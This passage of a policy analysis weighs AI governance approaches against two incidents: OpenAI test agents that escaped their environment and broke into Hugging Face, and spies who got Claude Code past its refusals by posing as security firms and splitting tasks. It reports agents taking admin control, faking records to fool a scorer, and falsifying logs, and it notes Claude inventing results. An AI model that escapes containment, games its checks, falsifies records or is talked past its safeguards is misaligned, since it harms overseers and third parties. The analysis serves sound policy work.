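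The argument that users would switch to foreign models is strong when equally capable ones are already available, but much weaker for a model well ahead of every open one. A government could therefore leave most open models alone and require a safety decision only for those that would greatly increase what the public can do. Unlike DeepSeek's levels, the test should have a fixed upper limit, so that one reckless release could not be used to justify another.

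Regulating hosts and uses leaves developers free to publish their models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for dropping export controls and focusing more on the firms that provide access to models, which it says are often better placed to act. Many people will use a hosted model because they don't want to maintain a server, so filters at the host would stop some misuse. But skilled criminals can run the model themselves or find a less careful host abroad.

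An article in Tech Policy Press takes a position between these two. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, like other AI companies. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary testing framework doesn't cover open models so far.

### Resilience when the other rules fail

Societal resilience means making an attack harder to carry out, or less damaging, whichever model the attacker uses. Goemans and colleagues give the example of companies that make DNA to order, which can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, check the customer, and refuse a suspicious order. A terrorist with an open model might get instructions for making a virus, but would still need the physical material.

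The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies with robust screening. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but the requirement doesn't apply to a terrorist without federal funding, who can look for a company that doesn't screen. Governments could make such companies harder to find by requiring every supplier to screen every order. Even then, screening might miss an unfamiliar sequence or an order divided between several companies.

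For software, resilience largely means fixing flaws sooner. The Firefox exploits that Epoch AI described work only while users are waiting for an update, so a browser company can reduce the danger by releasing the fix and the update closer together. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this kind of preparation should accompany technical safeguards and new standards for open models.

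The great advantage of these measures is that nobody has to find the attacker or the developer. But they move much of the cost from AI companies to the people AI might harm. A hospital with old equipment can't replace it every time a new model appears, and biological defences may take years to build. Governments would probably have to pay for some of this work.

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some time. AISI describes the lag as a chance for those with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before others can exploit them. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview for defensive work while keeping it out of general release. A hospital outside that group has the same few months to prepare but can't use the model to look for weaknesses in its systems.

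## How would each approach have applied to two real incidents?

Two real attacks offer a better test of the four approaches than the earlier examples, which used invented criminals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety test. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to spy on companies and governments. Most of what outsiders know about either case comes from the AI company involved.

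### How did OpenAI's agents get into Hugging Face?

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says it ran the test in an environment designed to keep the agents off the internet. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests so that it could measure the models' full ability. A research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained this model to be unusually persistent and never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

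| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another, and some reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' messages. They decide not to stop the test. |
| 5 July | After an internal tool crashes, staff find that agents had taken administrator control of it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes testing after repairs. |
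| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has cut off the intruders, discloses the attack. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents. It tells the public the next day. |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one machine, they had administrator access to several groups of machines.

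OpenAI also brought in outside investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI describes the agents as searching for the answers, but METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. About 7% of the records METR examined contained actions that agents had faked.

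Three researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR's numbers are better supported than the account of what OpenAI's staff knew and did, because that account comes only from OpenAI.

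### Which rules applied to OpenAI's test?

Hacking was already illegal, but few rules made specifically for AI applied to the test.

| Approach | AI-specific duty in force | Who would carry a duty | When it could have acted (inference) | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | None for an unreleased system | OpenAI, which built the test environment | Before, by requiring proven safeguards around the agents | Whether the environment could contain these models |
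| Entity | In California, following a published risk framework and sending the state summaries of internal risk assessments | OpenAI | Before, by making staff stop the test after an unexplained alert | What the agents' messages meant |
| Agent | None | OpenAI, and websites that agents log in to | Before, by limiting each agent's access | Which agent was behind each action |
| Cloud | None that covered this test | The companies hosting OpenAI's work | Probably only afterwards, through records | Any sign that the work was unusual |
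| Model | In California, a public report on release | OpenAI | Before, by requiring secure containment before dangerous tests | How the models behave when a task is impossible |

**Entity rules** fit this case best, because people at OpenAI had seen warning signs. A team noticed the messages and the internet access more than six weeks before the break-in, and the June alert came two weeks before it. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand the significance of the messages in early July. If staff had been required to stop the test until someone explained the messages, the attack might never have happened, though they could also have accepted a wrong explanation.

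California's law doesn't specify when a company must stop a test, so it left that decision to OpenAI. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. METR didn't check this claim. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who received one in June let the test continue.

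The duty to report incidents did not help either. According to Mission Local, a California emergency services official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI might not have to report it. Nobody was hurt, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. In July, no public evidence showed whether the agents had hidden what they were doing.

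METR published that evidence on 26 August, 16 days after the official spoke. Some agents had faked their records, though apparently to deceive an automated scorer and not a person. This strengthens the argument for reporting, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A report about the attack itself would have added little, because OpenAI went public one day after making the connection and California allows 15 days. No law required a report about the events of late May, but one would have been more useful. Under the same deadline, it would have reached the state by about 10 June, a month before the attack.

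European law probably has a similar gap. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack likely falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the duties for models with systemic risk start only when a company puts the model on the market. One could answer that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further than the Act because its commitments on incidents cover a model's whole life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In any case, the Commission gained its powers to demand access to models and impose fines only on 2 August, according to The Next Web.

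**System rules** would have applied only if they covered systems that a company builds for its own use. In OpenAI's preliminary follow-up tests, the instructions and software that it gives customers made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. This suggests that covering internal systems could matter a lot. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 1,000 of them would have attacked without these safeguards, ten would still attack after a hundredfold reduction, and one agent's discovery could help all the others.

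**Agent rules** could have helped inside OpenAI. Many agents shared one password for the internal tool, and separate passwords would have made it easier to trace and block each agent. An ID shown to outside websites would have done much less, because the agents logged in to Hugging Face with real users' passwords that they had found online. The case also shows why logs must be kept where agents can't change them, since some agents learned to falsify the record of their own actions.

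**Cloud rules** would probably not have prevented the attack. OpenAI ran part of its research environment on a public cloud, but the host would have seen a well-known customer running a lot of AI models, as OpenAI normally does.

**A model-level rule** that applied only at release would have come too late, and would never have covered the research model. The attack happened during the kind of test that model-level rules rely on to find dangerous capabilities. A better rule would require developers to prove they can contain a model before testing it for such capabilities. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a compute threshold that covered one would probably have covered both.

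### How did spies use Claude Code?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the spies got into a handful of them. The spies had built their own software around Claude Code, mostly from freely available security tools, and used it to run several copies of Claude at once.

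Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The spies got around this by claiming to work for real security companies and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's monitoring. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

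Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Measured by time, the human share was at most 14% in Anthropic's example of a single break-in, where Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. That share would be larger if it included the time people spent building the software. Claude also invented some results and exaggerated others, so the spies had to check its work.

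Outsiders can check little of Anthropic's account. Its report names no victims, gives no evidence for the link to China, and leaves out technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other security companies look for the same group. Anthropic could see only what the spies did with Claude. It also sells AI for defence against hackers, a use the report recommends. The account may still be true, but the 80% to 90% figure and the link to China are best treated as one company's claims.

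### Which rules applied to the espionage?

| Approach | AI-specific duty in force | Who would carry a duty | When it could have acted (inference) | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | No high-risk duties for a coding agent | Anthropic for Claude Code, and the spies for their own software | Before, by restricting attacks on live networks | Whether the targets had agreed to a security test |
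| Entity | None in American state law | Anthropic | During, by requiring staff to investigate and warn victims | Victims whose data never passed through Claude |
| Agent | None | Anthropic and its users | During, by tracing agents to a person | Who was really behind the accounts |
| Cloud | None | Anthropic, as the company hosting the model | Before, through identity checks, or during, through monitoring | The purpose of tasks that looked harmless |
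| Model | EU duties for the most capable models, which nobody could yet enforce | Anthropic | Before, through tests with realistic attack software | What the spies' software would add |

Anthropic noticed the spies more than three months before California's frontier AI law took effect, so the company's response was largely voluntary. That response shows what a law could require of other companies.

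**Cloud rules** fit this case best, if they also cover companies that host models. Anthropic could see the accounts, the requests and their rate, which reached several operations a second, while each victim could see only the attack on its own network. The combined checks described earlier might have exposed the spies sooner. But Anthropic hasn't published when the campaign began, so outsiders can't judge how much sooner it could have acted.

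America's rule on renting chips would have made no difference, because the spies could send their requests to a model that Anthropic was already running.

**System rules** would have been useless against the spies' own software, because a foreign intelligence operation won't register a product or test it for safety. They could still have applied to Claude Code. Security testers normally get written permission before they attack a client's network, so Anthropic could have asked to see that permission and contacted the client when in doubt. This would slow down honest testers, but a spy's target could tell Anthropic that it had not agreed to a test.

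**Agent rules** that rely on human approval would have failed. A person did approve the main steps, as good practice recommends, but that person was one of the spies. Agent IDs would also have failed, because the spies could have disguised their agents as ordinary users.

**Entity rules** could have made Anthropic's good conduct compulsory, for example by requiring every large developer to investigate misuse and warn victims quickly. They would have done more to limit the damage than to prevent it.

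**A model-level rule** might have led Anthropic to test Claude with similar tools before release. The company already knew the general danger. Its plain-language summary mentions evaluations showing that models' hacking abilities had doubled in six months. Monitoring exposed the spies, and a rule could also require a developer to set it up before releasing a model with such abilities.

### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

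Law and economics offers a way to choose between these possible duties. The *least-cost avoider* test, which the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi made famous, places a duty on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, even if someone else caused it.

Suppose a laboratory could have prevented an attack by spending $2 million on a more secure test environment, while the website its agents attacked could have protected itself for $100,000. But nobody knew beforehand which website the agents would attack. If 1,000 websites were equally likely targets, protecting them all would have cost $100 million, so the duty should fall on the laboratory.

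In the Hugging Face case, the test points clearly to OpenAI. It designed the experiment, controlled the network and had several warnings, and it could have postponed the experiment while it investigated. No one has published the costs, but a delay of a few weeks is very unlikely to have cost more than protecting every website the agents might have reached.

Others could have taken easy precautions too. Agents found 14 working Hugging Face passwords in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, and the company could have searched its public files for such passwords and cancelled them. OpenAI could have removed the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, which made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

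It is less clear who could have prevented the espionage at the lowest cost. The spies could have prevented it for nothing, but a legal duty on them is useless if no court can reach them. Anthropic could monitor all 30 attacks, so it could probably detect the campaign at the lowest cost. Preventing it would have cost more, because Anthropic would have had to question many honest security testers to find a few spies. The targets could instead have fixed weaknesses in their networks, which would have cost more in total but would also have protected them against attackers who didn't use Claude.

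Under the test, an AI company is therefore responsible in both cases, but for different reasons and with different duties. OpenAI had to control its own experiment before anything went wrong, which falls under entity governance, while Anthropic had to notice what its customers were doing, which is closer to cloud governance. If the spies had bought access through a start-up's coding assistant, the start-up might have known them better than Anthropic did. If they had run an open-weight model on their own server, nobody could have watched their requests, and the duty would have fallen mainly on the targets.

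Consequences look clearer in hindsight, which is a weakness of judging the approaches by past incidents. In June, the OpenAI staff who let the test continue were weighing a definite interruption against a danger that had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. A legislature is in much the same position, because it has to set duties in advance.

### How far can two cases be trusted?

The two incidents don't show what would have happened under different rules or how common such attacks are. We know about the espionage because Anthropic detected it and chose to publish. A company with poor monitoring might have missed it. The same problem affects OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki in May, and outside researchers found out before the company did, according to The Next Web.

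Both cases involved hacking and large American companies running closed models on systems they controlled. These similarities favour some approaches, and the approaches could easily rank differently in a case about biological weapons, a small company or a downloaded model. Compute monitoring did poorly here, but that is no reason to abandon it, because neither case tested it against a hidden training run, which is what cloud providers are best placed to find.

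### What did companies and authorities do afterwards?

The companies' responses drew on every approach.

| Response | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July | Model |
| OpenAI built stronger barriers around its test environments | System |
| OpenAI extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions | Agent |
| OpenAI began defining who must respond to an alert and who may stop a test | Entity |
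| Anthropic banned the spies' accounts | Cloud, in its role as host |
| Anthropic improved its filters for hacking requests | System |

OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It had no such rule in June, and it could change this one because it is only company policy.

Officials focused on OpenAI as an organisation. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding information from the company (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Delaware then opened an investigation, a year after approving OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

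California sued OpenAI on 16 November under general laws that apply to any business. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

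California wants $2,500 for each violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, though the court could count them differently. The state also wants an order requiring secure test environments and monitoring. That order matters much more than the penalty. It would impose the kind of duty that California's frontier AI law left out.

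The attack also changed the argument about that law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047 told Mission Local they had no regrets, and one of them, Ro Khanna, said regulation should be federal. OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law that replaced the bill, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to agree a safety pact among themselves, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).
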